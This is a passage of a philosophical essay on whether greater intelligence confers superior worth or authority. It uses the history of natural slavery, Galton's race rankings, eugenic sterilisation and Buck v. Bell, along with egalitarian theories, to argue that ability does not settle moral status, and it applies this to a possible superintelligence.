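# Whether greater intelligence makes one being superior to another

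## What it can mean to call one being superior to another

To call one being superior to another is to place it higher on some scale. People have placed humans above other animals, some humans above others, and lately a possible future artificial intelligence above all of them. They usually base the ranking on intelligence, reasoning roughly that a being more intelligent than we are is superior to us, and so may rank above us. The argument is of interest now because of the prospect of superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. That definition doesn't mention worth or rights. Whether they follow from it depends a good deal on what "superior" means in the argument, since the word has at least six senses that people don't keep separate in ordinary speech.

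### Six senses of the word

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. It has several parts, and a being can improve in one without improving in the others. Someone who calls a being superior may mean only that it has more of this ability, or more of a narrower one such as memory or calculation. That is a claim about what the being can do, and tests can in principle settle it.

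One being can be superior to another in power, meaning the ability to bring about what it wants, even against resistance. Generals use this sense when they speak of a superior force, and the losing side can admit that the other army was superior without conceding that it had the better cause. Intelligence often brings power, but so do weapons, money and followers, and many clever people have very little power. Being superior in power doesn't imply being superior in any other way, unless someone can show that strength gives a right.

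Merit is how well a being does by some standard of excellence, such as skill at chess or nursing. Moral goodness concerns character and conduct, such as whether a being is honest, kind and fair. Intelligence helps with many kinds of merit but is less closely linked to moral goodness. Williams (2005), in *The Idea of Equality*, grants that intelligence has some bearing on a virtuous life. He also describes a line of thought, found in its purest form in Kant, that natural capacities cannot themselves carry moral worth, since people who have them are "as gifted for vice as for virtue".

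A being has moral status if its interests must count for its own sake. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) explains that harming such a being is bad in at least one respect, and that any justification for the harm must take this into account. The chapter compares levels of moral status with the British peerage, in which earls rank above viscounts and viscounts above barons. Most people put ordinary adult humans on one level, "full" moral status, and other animals somewhere below it. Philosophers use "person" to mean a being with the capacities, such as responding to reasons, that they commonly think give it full moral status. The chapter leaves open the possibility of a higher level, whose hypothetical occupants philosophers call post-persons.

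Inherent worth is closely related to moral status. It is the value a being has for its own sake, apart from its merits and usefulness. Hobbes wrote that the worth of a man is his price, or what others would give for the use of his power. Kant, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), wrote instead that a person is "exalted above all price" and has dignity. A surgeon has a higher price than a porter in Hobbes's sense, but that does not settle whether the surgeon has more dignity in Kant's sense.

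Authority is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to obey, as distinct from the power to make them comply. A robber with a gun has power over a shopkeeper but no authority. Kirby (2017), in *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, argues that political philosophers conflate worth and authority when they say that all humans are equals. For Kirby, equal worth means that each individual's good has equal moral significance, and equal authority means that nobody is under the natural authority of anyone else. One can hold the first and deny the second, as in an older Christian picture Kirby describes, in which all souls have equal value before God, yet one serves God as a peasant and another as a king. In that picture, the king's authority must come from something other than his worth.

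### Superior as what?

The philosopher Susana Monsó holds that one can measure superiority only against some standard, and that humans are plausibly superior to other animals only by human-centred standards. In his 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach gave a logical reason for a similar view about the word "good".

Geach divided adjectives into two sorts, predicative and attributive. "Red" is predicative, because "this is a red car" breaks up into "this is red" and "this is a car". One person could see from far off that the thing is red, a keener-sighted but colour-blind friend could see that it is a car, and together they would know that it is a red car. They could not find out that it is a good car in this way, because "good" is attributive. It needs a noun, and the noun helps to fix what counts as good. The qualities of a good knife are different from those of a good doctor, and Geach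 points out that one can call a man a good burglar without commending him.

A good A that is also a B need not be a good B. In Geach's example, a chess move is a human act, but it is not a good human act just because it is a good chess move. The same is true of "superior". If a machine is a superior mathematician, and a mathematician is a being of some kind, it does not follow that the machine is a superior being.

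"Superior" works like "better", whose scale changes with the noun, so the better of two chess players may be the worse of two friends. Not all comparatives work this way. A big flea is not a big animal, but the bigger of two fleas is also the bigger of two animals, because size has the same scale whatever is being measured. When someone says that a being is superior to us, it is therefore useful to ask what it is superior as.

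A superintelligence would be superior as a reasoner almost by definition, but it is unclear what it would mean for it to be superior as a being. Geach thought the words "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply a standard of goodness, and "being" seems just as empty. Some philosophers, whom Geach called Objectivists, believe that something can be good without being good as a particular kind of thing, as when they say that pleasure is good. Geach objected that nobody had given a coherent account of this property. Even if the Objectivists are right, someone who says that an AI would be superior in absolute value, meaning something like inherent worth, still has to show that intelligence brings such worth.

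### Two kinds of respect

People usually demand respect for those they call superior, and "respect" has a matching ambiguity. Many moralists say that all persons are entitled to respect, yet people also think that some individuals deserve it and others don't. In his 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect", which Lingle quotes and criticises in *Rethinking Respect*, Stephen Darwall answered this puzzle by arguing that the word names two attitudes.

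Appraisal respect is thinking well of a person for their excellences, above all those of character. It comes in degrees, and a person can lose it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. People can have it for laws, other people's feelings, dangerous things and the office of a judge. It is not always equal, since a judge receives a deference in court that the spectators do not. The recognition respect due to persons as such is equal, because it responds to the fact that someone is a person, and on the usual view that fact does not vary with talent or virtue.

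Darwall's appraisal respect is also narrower than admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it concerns moral quality, or traits that bear on moral quality. People may admire a swindler's brilliance without having any appraisal respect for the swindler. The same entry describes a finer classification, which the philosopher Hudson proposed in 1980, and its four kinds of respect fit the senses of "superior" rather well. Evaluative respect, as for a fine scholar, corresponds to merit. Obstacle respect, as a tennis player has for an opponent's strong backhand, corresponds to power. Directive respect is for things such as rules and rights claims, and institutional respect is for offices and those who hold them; both relate to authority. A person who feels respect for a very capable machine could be feeling any of these. If it is wariness of what the machine might do, it resembles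 a sailor's respect for the sea and doesn't imply that the machine has any authority.

Williams illustrates the difference between merit in a role and standing as a person with a man who spends his whole life trying to build a machine that could not possibly work. A historian of technology will classify him as a failed inventor, and his constant effort is irrelevant to that judgment. His effort does matter from what Williams calls the human point of view, because he is a man who wanted to be a successful inventor. He has no merit as an inventor, but he still has a claim on others to consider how his life looks to him.

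The history of the words may partly explain why people so easily infer higher standing from excellence. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, argues that the hierarchical notion of respect is the fundamental one and that the Enlightenment, particularly Kant, brought about the shift to an egalitarian meaning. "Dignity" too once meant high social rank. Lingle tries to derive recognition respect for persons from appraisal respect, which she takes to be an inclination to see things from someone's perspective because one values that perspective. If she succeeds, Darwall's two kinds of respect have a common source. That would still not justify ranking persons by intelligence, since Lingle agrees that respecting a person's rights does not depend on the person's merits.

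### When "more intelligent" gives no single order

Even the claim about ability can fail to produce a ranking. A might score 9 out of 10 at abstract reasoning and 4 at understanding other people, while B scores 5 and 7. If reasoning has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and understanding people has the weight 1 − *w*, then A's total is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and B's is 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*). A comes out ahead if *w* is above 3/7, about 0.43, and B if it is below. With equal weights, A wins by 6.5 to 6. With a third of the weight on reasoning, B wins by about 6.3 to 5.7. The correct weight depends on whether one wants a codebreaker or a mediator, so the comparison again lacks the noun that Geach's argument requires.

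If one being has all of another's capacities and more, we can rank their capacities without weighing them against each other. Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?*, takes this argument from the philosopher James Anderson, who was comparing Socrates with a pig. Animals have a plant's capacities and more, and humans have an animal's capacities and more, so the comparison is between swine and "swine-plus". Swine-plus has the superior set whether or not thinking is a higher capacity than digesting. The argument is good where it applies, but it doesn't settle how humans compare with cheetahs, which can outrun any human. Ranking those two overall requires weighing speed against reason, and Schmidtz allows that different forms of life may not be comparable at all.

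Clean wins, in which one being leads on every ability, become rarer as one counts more abilities. If scores on different abilities were independent and never tied, one of two beings would lead on both of two abilities half the time, on all of five abilities one time in 16, and on all of ten one time in 512. Clean wins are more common when abilities rise together. A superintelligence would come close to a clean win over humans, since it would lead on nearly all cognitive tasks and so come first under nearly any weighting of them. The choice of weights is a serious problem when comparing systems with uneven abilities, but it would rarely change the result when comparing the cognitive abilities of humans and a superintelligence. That result would not cover anything other than cognitive ability.

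### Four beings compared

A being can be superior to another in one sense but not in others, and this is easiest to see in particular cases. The entries below follow ordinary judgements and assume that the chess engine has no feelings or wants.

| Sense | Chess engine | Tyrant | Brilliant but cruel surgeon | Kind person with a learning disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Very high at chess, nothing elsewhere | Ordinary | High | Low on most tests |
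| Power | None | Very great | Some, inside the hospital | Little |
| Merit | Superb as a chess player | Bad as a ruler, skilled at staying one | Superb at operating, poor at comforting | Good as a friend |
| Moral goodness | Does not apply | Very low | Low | High |
| Moral status | None, on most views | Full | Full | Full |
| Authority | None | Claims it without the right | Over the surgical team, through the post | None over others |

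No one ranks highest in every row. The tyrant beats the surgeon only on power. The surgeon's authority comes with the job, so an equally gifted surgeon visiting for the day would have none over the same team. A patient should choose the surgeon for an operation, but might do better with the fourth person if frightened the night before.

The row for moral status is the one readers might dispute. Some philosophers think that people who commit terrible crimes forfeit their claim to respect, which would lower the tyrant's status; others hold that even torturers keep it. Most theories of full moral status appeal to mental capacities, and *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists several candidates, including the ability to will, self-awareness and the capacity to care. The person with a learning disability has all three, since they are kind to others and mean to be. These theories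 have serious difficulty accounting for infants and people with severe impairments, but this person is in neither group.

### Where the meaning shifts

With the senses separate, the original inference looks like this:

1. A is more intelligent than B.
2. So A is superior to B.
3. So A matters more than B, and A's interests should count for more.
4. So A may rank above B, and B should do as A directs.

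If "superior" in step 2 means "superior in intelligence", the step is harmless and only repeats step 1, provided that the abilities can be ranked at all. In step 3, the meaning of "superior" shifts from ability to moral status. Peter Singer denied that logic compels this shift. In a passage that *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes, he argued that a difference in ability between two people need not justify any difference in the consideration we give to their interests. Step 4 then moves from moral status to authority. Schmidtz thinks that humans are in some ways superior to other species, but he accepts that such claims "do not easily translate into justifications of domination".

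In another version, the cleverer being is wiser, therefore morally better, and therefore fit to rule. A further version omits step 3 and goes directly from knowing better to ruling, a step that Kirby finds in Plato and Aristotle. Each version relies on an ambiguity, so the argument is invalid as it stands, though its conclusion could still be true. A defender can repair it by adding the missing premises, such as that moral status rises with intelligence, or that whoever judges better has a right to be obeyed. These are substantial moral claims that no measurement of intelligence could establish.

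## How people have been ranked by intelligence

Elitism here means moving from the claim that some people are more able, which is often true, to the claim that the more able stand above the rest. People have used the second claim to defend slavery, selective breeding and forced sterilisation. Most of those who made it also had bad evidence about who was able. Better evidence would have spared some of their victims, but it would not have justified placing the more able above the rest.

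### The natural slave

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He began with the claim that every whole made of parts has a ruling part and an obeying part. The soul rules the body, and humans rule tame animals, which are safer under human rule. He held that when two people differ as much as soul and body do, the one who can use the mind to plan ahead is the natural master, and the one who can only carry out the plans with the body is the natural slave. He thought this arrangement was good for both.

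Aristotle wrote that the slave has "no deliberative faculty at all", but also that slaves share in reason enough to follow it. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle cannot have meant that natural slaves were unable to reason. Aristotle believed that non-Greeks in general were natural slaves, yet he knew that the Egyptians had invented mathematics and that the Persian king Xerxes had organised an invasion of Greece. On Heath's reading, natural slaves lack a particular kind of practical thought. Someone who sees a hungry person and some food can work out that handing over the food would help. A good deliberator also notices that the food belongs to somebody else, and looks for another way to help. Heath suggests that Aristotle's natural slave can plan for a single goal but cannot fit the plan to everything else that matters in living well.

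If Heath is right, a natural slave could be an excellent engineer, and Aristotle was not ranking people by general intelligence. Aristotle also insisted that ruler and subject differ in kind, and that a difference of degree never amounts to a difference in kind. His theory therefore offers less support than it seems to for people who want to rule others because they are somewhat cleverer.

The theory also has problems on its own terms. Aristotle admitted that some slaves have the bodies of free men and that nobody can see a soul, so a buyer at a slave market could not tell a natural slave from someone who had merely been captured. He held that women have the deliberative faculty, though "without authority", and that men should still rule them permanently, which suggests that having the faculty did not determine who ruled. If a person plans badly, that is a reason to help them, or at most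 to appoint a guardian to manage their affairs for their sake. It does not justify making them a slave, which Aristotle calls a "living possession" serving the master's needs.

### Galton's comparison of races

For most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans defended the right to rule by appeal to God or birth, and prized piety above cleverness, according to *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020), a history of how people have used the concept of intelligence. Cave dates the return of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. By the nineteenth century, scientists were trying to measure intelligence. They first measured skulls, but that project failed when the facts did not fit.

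Francis Galton, an English scientist, tried to measure ability more directly. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he argued that ability is inherited and that people could breed "a highly-gifted race of men" much as they breed fast horses. His evidence was largely that eminent men had eminent relatives. He took high reputation to be a fairly accurate test of high ability, which is a serious weakness because a judge's son inherits his father's connections as well as whatever talent the father had.

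Galton sorted men into classes by how rare their ability was, so that class C was one man in 16, class D one in 64 and class F about one in 4,300. *Francis Galton*, from Theories of Race, reprints the chapter in which he compared whole peoples. He estimated that Africans were on average about two grades below the English, and that the ancient Athenians were nearly two grades above them. He based the Athenian estimate on 14 illustrious men in a century among some 45,000 free-born men who lived past fifty, or about one in 3,200, and left out Attica's 400,000 slaves and labourers. He conceded that social disadvantages ruled out a proper comparison of achievements for Black Americans, most of whom had been slaves until a few years earlier. He still made the comparison, using anecdotes about servants and travellers' impressions of African chiefs.

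In his chapter "The Comparative Worth of Different Races", Galton tried to compare races' capacity to produce judges, commanders, poets and the like, which is a matter of ability and merit. He gave no argument that this capacity determines a people's worth. Yet he regretted that the Athenians had not multiplied and spread over large countries, "displacing inferior populations", because he thought civilisation would have gained so much. By his own figures, the English were as far below the Athenians as Africans were below the English, so the English would have been among the populations to displace.

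Galton similarly moves from unequal ability to unequal worth when he objects to "pretensions of natural equality", a remark quoted on the biographical page *Sir Francis Galton F.R.S. 1822-1911*. He was rejecting the idea that babies are born much alike and differ later only through effort. One can agree with him that this idea is false and still hold that the babies matter equally. Galton expected the public to accept a ranking. Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes Galton's prediction that if the people on a register of the gifted were plainly finer than everyone else in every respect, others would recognise their superiority, "democracy notwithstanding".

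### Tests and sterilisation

In 1883 Galton coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by controlling who has children. The eugenics movement soon had a better way to measure intelligence than reputation. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a set of short, varied tasks to find children who were far enough behind to need special education. Binet did not design the test to rank people in general, according to Cave, but American psychologists, several of them eugenicists, adapted it to do so. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". He also worried that children with low scores would grow up to have children of their own.

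During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked "Nordic" people highest, Black Americans lowest, and other Europeans in between, closer to the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. By then, according to Cave, the analysis had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as the Nazis were gaining strength.

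Some states went beyond excluding people and sterilised them. Under a Virginia law of 1924, the superintendent of a state institution could have an inmate sterilised for hereditary "insanity" or "imbecility" if he thought it best for the patient and for society. Carrie Buck, who was eighteen that year, and her mother both lived in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Officials classed both women and Carrie's child as feeble-minded. The superintendent obtained an order to sterilise Carrie, which was challenged in the US Supreme Court on the ground that the law denied her due process and the equal protection of the laws.

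In *Buck v. Bell*, the Court upheld the sterilization order and the law, with only Justice Butler dissenting. Holmes (1927) wrote the opinion. He found the procedure careful, since Virginia gave inmates notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, so he turned to whether a state could ever order sterilization. He argued that the public may call on its best citizens to give their lives, and may therefore ask a lesser sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilization, and he ended the main argument with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He answered the complaint that the law applied only to people in institutions by saying that a state may begin with those it can reach.

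Neither comparison is close, because vaccination protects the person who receives it, and states do not usually conscript soldiers to reduce the number of people like them. Holmes also played down what Buck would lose, calling such sacrifices "often not felt to be such by those concerned".

Stern (2021), a historian of eugenics, estimates that about 60,000 people were sterilised under US state laws between 1907 and the 1970s. Thirty-two states had passed such laws by 1937. Teaching American History's introduction to Holmes's opinion gives a total of almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. According to the encyclopedia entry *Buck v. Bell*, later Supreme Court opinions have "all but expressly abrogated" the decision, though the Court has never formally overruled it.

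### What Cave thinks AI inherited

Cave argues that people move easily from judging someone's ability to ranking them because "intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. He thinks the evaluation carries over into talk about artificial intelligence, and suggests five ways it might.

Cave argues that people in the AI field credit intelligence with too much. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that many people in earlier centuries would have named industriousness or moral virtue instead, and that psychologists who study intelligence do not claim that their tests measure wisdom or altruism. He also connects the emphasis on intelligence to who enters the field, citing a study which found that academic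 disciplines that stress brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. He thinks the old link between intelligence and the mastery of nature encourages people to expect AI to solve climate change. He also thinks the link between intelligence and the professional class leads them to worry more about lawyers' jobs than about the poor, whom automated systems are more likely to harm.

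Finally, Cave suggests that people raised to believe the cleverer are natural masters will expect superintelligent machines to enslave them, and that those whose own position rests on this belief have the most to lose. In his view, powerful AI would force them either to give up their position to the machines or to give up the belief that intelligence entitles anyone to such a position.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The history is well documented, and the finding about brilliance comes from a survey, though a correlation across disciplines does not show what keeps people out. The other links are hypotheses, as Cave partly acknowledges. He does not test them, for example by comparing how much people fear AI in societies with different histories. Even if his explanation of the fear is correct, the fear could still be reasonable, because a machine could be dangerous without having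 any right to rule. Cave takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound, and says that its misuse does not discredit the whole field.

### Newton was nobody's lord

Thomas Jefferson made the best-known reply to the step a century before the army tests. The French bishop Henri Grégoire had sent him a book on the literature of Black writers, hoping to change his mind about their abilities. Jefferson's answer of 25 February 1809, part of which Monticello publishes as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, was that he would be glad to see his doubts refuted. He had formed them in his own state, where Black people had few chances to develop their talents and fewer to use them. But "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", he went on, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him "Lord of the person or property of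 others". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Newton was superior to others in understanding.
2. Newton was not, on that account, lord of anyone else's person or property.
3. So superior understanding does not by itself make anyone lord of others.

Jefferson accepted that people differ in talent but denied that this gives them different ranks, so on his argument nobody's rights depend on a test result. Grégoire instead denied the difference, collecting examples of Black achievement. False claims about ability do need correcting, as Brigham's influence on immigration law shows. But if people's rights depended on the correction, a new test with a worse result would put those rights in doubt again.

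Jefferson's argument relies on premise 2, which he expected his reader to accept and did not justify; philosophers have since looked elsewhere for the grounds of human equality. The example also does not quite refute Aristotle, who could have agreed that Newton had no claim over his neighbours, since they were able to run their own lives. Anyone who thinks a much larger gap in understanding would make a difference would have to explain why, because the size of the gap is still only a fact about understanding.

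Jefferson himself owned hundreds of slaves over his lifetime, according to the introduction to *Letter to Henri Gregoire by Thomas Jefferson* on the site Constituting America. The polite tone of his letter was also misleading. That October, he told a friend that Grégoire's "credulity" had led him to gather up every story he could (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow, 8 Oct. 1809*, published by Monticello). Jefferson's argument does not depend on his character, but his low opinion of Black people's talents did not excuse his owning slaves, because he had already written that talent was irrelevant.

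### What is wrong with rank

Jefferson's argument removes one supposed justification for lordship, but it doesn't explain what is bad about ranks. Relational egalitarians try to explain this by arguing that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about how much each person has.

In a passage quoted in *Freedom And Equality*, on the blog emptywheel, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defines social hierarchy as "durable group inequalities that are systematically sustained by laws, norms, or habits". She distinguishes hierarchies of command, esteem and standing. In a hierarchy of command, some give orders and others must obey. An essay for the American Social Science Research Council describes the other two. In a hierarchy of esteem, superiors monopolise honours, while others despise or shun those at the bottom. In a hierarchy of standing, third parties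 give weight to the interests of superiors when deciding what to do, and much less or none to those of inferiors. The same groups usually rank highest in all three, but not always. Under the old law of coverture, a woman who married into wealth could enjoy more esteem than any worker and still be powerless against her husband.

Slavery is the extreme case of a hierarchy of command, and Galton's register would have been a formal hierarchy of esteem. Carrie Buck's case is an especially clear example of low standing. The state heard her case at every stage, and Holmes took the hearings as proof of fair treatment, but he gave her interest in having children hardly any weight against the public's interest. A chess rating, by contrast, ranks people without creating a hierarchy in Anderson's sense, because nobody has to obey the higher-rated player or neglect the needs of the lower-rated one. According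 to emptywheel, Anderson rejects all three hierarchies after testing them against ideas of the good, the just and the virtuous.

Niko Kolodny, in his book *The Pecking Order*, argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority* (2025), a critic's comment on the book, contrasts this kind of theory with two others, one that treats people's basic social claims as rights against intrusion and one that treats them as interests in leading a fulfilling life. A slave whose master is kind, never interferes and provides everything the slave could want may have a good life, and nobody is in fact intruding on it. Kolodny's view explains why the slave still has a complaint, which is that another person is the slave's master.

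Kolodny does not think every inequality of power makes someone an inferior. An employee takes orders from a manager, but whether this makes the employee an inferior depends partly on whether the orders stop at the end of the working day, whether the manager is bound by rules, and whether the employee can afford to leave. A sceptic may still ask why being somebody's inferior is bad if nothing else bad comes of it. Kolodny treats the complaint as basic, and whether readers find this satisfying probably depends on how they react to cases like the kind master.

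### Selecting the able

Modern societies often choose people by ability, and there is a good case for doing so. Suppose one surgeon loses 2 patients in 100 at a certain operation and another loses 6. A hospital that performs the operation 500 times a year can expect 20 fewer deaths a year if it appoints the first. That benefits everyone who may need the operation, including the surgeon who was turned down. Wolff writes in *Equality and Hierarchy* that liberal egalitarians commonly defend such arrangements. They hold that esteem for valued qualities does no harm if it leads only to praise, and that positions with higher rewards can be acceptable when they serve a justified purpose and everyone has had a genuine chance to compete for them. Wolff adds that hierarchies between groups remain a problem.

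This defence gives the hospital a strong reason to appoint the better surgeon, and perhaps to pay her well, but no reason to treat her before a porter when both fall ill. Jefferson seems to have seen the difference, since he wanted a "natural aristocracy" of "virtue and talents" in government but denied that talent made anyone lord over others.

The sociologist Michael Young doubted that a society could rank people by intelligence without also ranking them by worth. He meant his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), which popularized the word "meritocracy", as a warning. The book describes a future Britain that defines merit as intelligence plus effort and selects for it very efficiently. A labourer in the old class system could tell himself that he was as good as his employer but had never had a chance, whereas a labourer in Young's meritocracy has had every chance and been judged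 inferior on his test results. The schools have also taken the ablest children out of the working class, so it has lost the people who might have spoken for it.

Michael Sandel makes a related argument about actual societies in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). He accepts that people should look for a competent dentist, but he objects to the attitudes that grow up around selection. He argues that successful people come to believe they deserve everything success brings, though they did nothing to earn their talents or to be born in a society that prizes them. In his view, this belief makes them arrogant, while the unsuccessful feel humiliated because they come to believe they have only themselves to blame.

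Selection can also produce the group hierarchies that Wolff finds troubling. Threet points out in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that people tend to marry others of similar education, which separates social networks and concentrates power and opportunity in some of them, even if nobody intends it. A diverse society might avoid a general ranking if different people admired different things and everyone was good at something. But when most people come to admire the same few traits, Threet argues, everyday expressions of esteem can build an informal status hierarchy. Belief in merit does not guarantee fair selection. Cave cites a 2010 study that found that managers in organisations that endorse meritocracy favoured men over women who performed equally well.

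A defender of selection by examination can reply that the alternatives humiliate people too. Being barred from medicine because one's father was a porter is hardly kinder than failing an examination, and it is also worse for patients. Young's book is fiction and does not measure how much worse it is to lose fairly than to be shut out. But Young and Sandel can make their point without abolishing the examination. They need only show that it does real harm to those who fail, and that much of this harm comes from the belief that those who pass are better people. Sandel suggests that highly selective universities set a standard for admission and then choose by lottery among all the applicants who meet it. Applicants who lost the draw could attribute their rejection to luck, though those who fell short of the standard still could not.

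## Why greater intelligence may not mean greater worth

Jefferson's remark about Newton does not explain what makes people equal. To explain why a human life matters more than a mouse's, people tend to cite reason, or a related capacity such as self-consciousness or the ability to act on principles. But some people reason much better than others, and if reason gives humans their worth, one would expect better reasoners to have more worth.

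### Three beliefs that fit badly together

Many people hold all of the following:

1. Humans have more inherent worth than other animals because they have higher mental capacities.
2. Some humans have these capacities to a higher degree than others.
3. All humans have equal inherent worth.

One can believe that humans have greater worth than mice because of their greater mental capacity, and also that all humans have equal worth, without outright contradiction. But anyone who holds both beliefs has to explain why a difference in mental capacity affects worth between a human and a mouse but not between two humans. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer, who pressed it. Arneson imagines a moral theory that ranks tall people above short people and makes everyone over six feet a first-class citizen. If height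 matters so much, it is odd that the theory gives no higher rank to people who are taller still. Other capacities raise the same difficulty. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, points out that people also differ in how well they can care for others, so basing worth on kindness instead of reason would not help.

Appealing to membership in the human species does not obviously help either. Arneson imagines meeting aliens that look like green slime but are capable of rational, autonomous agency. He thinks it would be wrong for humans to refuse them respectful treatment merely because they belong to another species.

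One could instead give up the third belief. David Gauthier's theory derives morality from constraints that self-interested agents would agree to, and it avoids the problem because it does not guarantee anyone equal status. Beings with little power to harm or benefit others would get little or nothing from the agreement. Most defenders of human equality would find this unacceptable, and the theory would give humans little protection against a far more powerful being.

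McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes two problems. The separation problem is to show that all humans have a claim to a higher form of consideration than any animal, and the equality problem is to show that all humans have this claim equally. Solving one can make the other harder, because many animals are likely to share any property that every human has.

McMahan discusses, without endorsing, a fairly precise account of what equality requires. This equal wrongness thesis holds that killing an innocent person is no less wrong if the victim is old, gloomy, disagreeable or unintelligent. It leaves some hard cases open, such as a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks, with a 20-year-old trapped on one and a 90-year-old on the other. Some liberals would divert it towards the 90-year-old, who has less to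 lose, while others would toss a coin. Both can believe that the two people have equal worth, because they disagree about whether the size of a person's loss should affect the choice.

### Rawls's circle

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared people to points inside a circle. A point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, meaning one that everything within a certain range has equally. He proposed that people are equal because they all have at least a minimum of moral personality, which is the capacity for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice. This is a version of the threshold view, on which everyone who has enough of a relevant capacity has equal moral status, however much more of it some have. The rival graded view is that moral status rises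 with the capacity.

Two points inside a circle are equally inside it, but they can differ in their distance from the centre, and Rawls needs a reason for ignoring that difference. Arneson agrees that Rawls picked roughly the right capacities. But a sense of justice involves a steady disposition to act as one thinks fair and some ability to work out what is fair, and people have both to different degrees. Arneson finds no plausible reason in Rawls for disregarding these differences above the minimum required for equal status. He also complains that Rawls never says where that line is. A thick line, with a zone of uncertain status in the middle, would prevent a tiny difference in capacity from deciding everything. But Arneson thinks its position would still be arbitrary, and it would not explain why differences above it don't count.

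Many ordinary thresholds reasonably give the same rights to everyone who meets them. A racing driver has no greater right to use the roads than someone who only just passed the driving test, because the test is there to keep dangerous drivers off the road and everyone who passes is safe enough. Rawls can defend a threshold for equal justice in a similar way, since he thought that people owe justice to those who can give it in return. A lawyer may understand a contract far better than the shopkeeper who signs it with her, but it binds them equally. The comparison with a driving test helps explain why people who cooperate should have equal rights. It helps less with inherent worth, which nobody grants for a purpose as they would a licence. An opponent could also argue that people with a stronger sense of justice give more justice and so should receive more.

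Christiano (2014) defends an equality based on rationality, but ends with two options that do not entirely satisfy him. One is to accept that people who differ in their ability to reason are somewhat unequal in status, though equal in another respect. The other, which he slightly prefers, is to treat differences in reasoning above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which do not affect anyone's status but call for some kind of redistribution. Under this second option, reasoning brilliantly would not entitle anyone to more respect, though people who reason poorly might have a claim to more help.

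*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* is more pessimistic. It rejects the common reply that thresholds are merely vague, and argues that crossing one can raise a being's status only moderately. Two beings on opposite sides can still differ greatly in status, but only because they are far from the threshold. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to reconcile the equality of persons with their superiority over animals.

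Basing worth on a property that does not come in degrees would avoid this problem. Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons differ from other agents in having second-order volitions, or desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A smoker has one if she wants her desire to quit to override her craving. Arneson replies by imagining two kinds of deer that are alike, except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze. The deer that feel this revulsion have a second-order volition, but it would be absurd to count them as persons because of it. He also imagines aliens who never form desires about their desires, because they reason well and nearly always do what they judge best, yet who still seem to be persons.

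A property can be all-or-nothing and still be too trivial to justify a difference in worth. Ebert's *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* tentatively proposes a property that isn't trivial: phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. If he is right, a genius and a person of low intelligence have equal worth because both are conscious. But many animals are conscious too, so his proposal explains why humans are equal by giving up on explaining why they would have greater worth than those animals.

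### Carter on refusing to measure

Ian Carter tries to supply the reason that Rawls left out. In a 2011 article, he argued that respecting people as agents involves taking them at face value, without looking inside them to see how good their judgement is. He called this "opacity respect", because it means treating anyone who has reached the minimum as opaque. For example, a doctor needs a patient's consent before operating. She may check that the patient is competent to give it, but she does not give a quick-witted patient's refusal more weight than a slow one's.

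Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that nobody has to pretend that people's capacities are equal. He argues that societies construct moral and political status and should base it on the range property, not directly on the varying capacities that underlie that property.

Critics have objected that people judge one another's abilities all the time, and that banning this would be absurd. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers by distinguishing two versions of his account. In one, only the state has to treat people as opaque, which means not assessing certain capacities. In the other, both individuals and the state must disregard the basic capacities that make someone an agent, and the state must also disregard certain others. Either version would presumably allow an orchestra to audition violinists.

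Carter explains well why someone who already respects people equally should not measure their capacities. It is less clear that he gives anyone a reason to respect them equally in the first place. A believer in the graded view could say that refusing to look at a difference does not stop it from mattering. Someone also has to look at people's capacities at least once to find out who has reached the minimum. A weaker objection is that some differences are too large to miss. A judge may be unable to help noticing that one witness is brilliant, but Carter's rule concerns what she does with that fact.

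### Singer's rule for weighing interests

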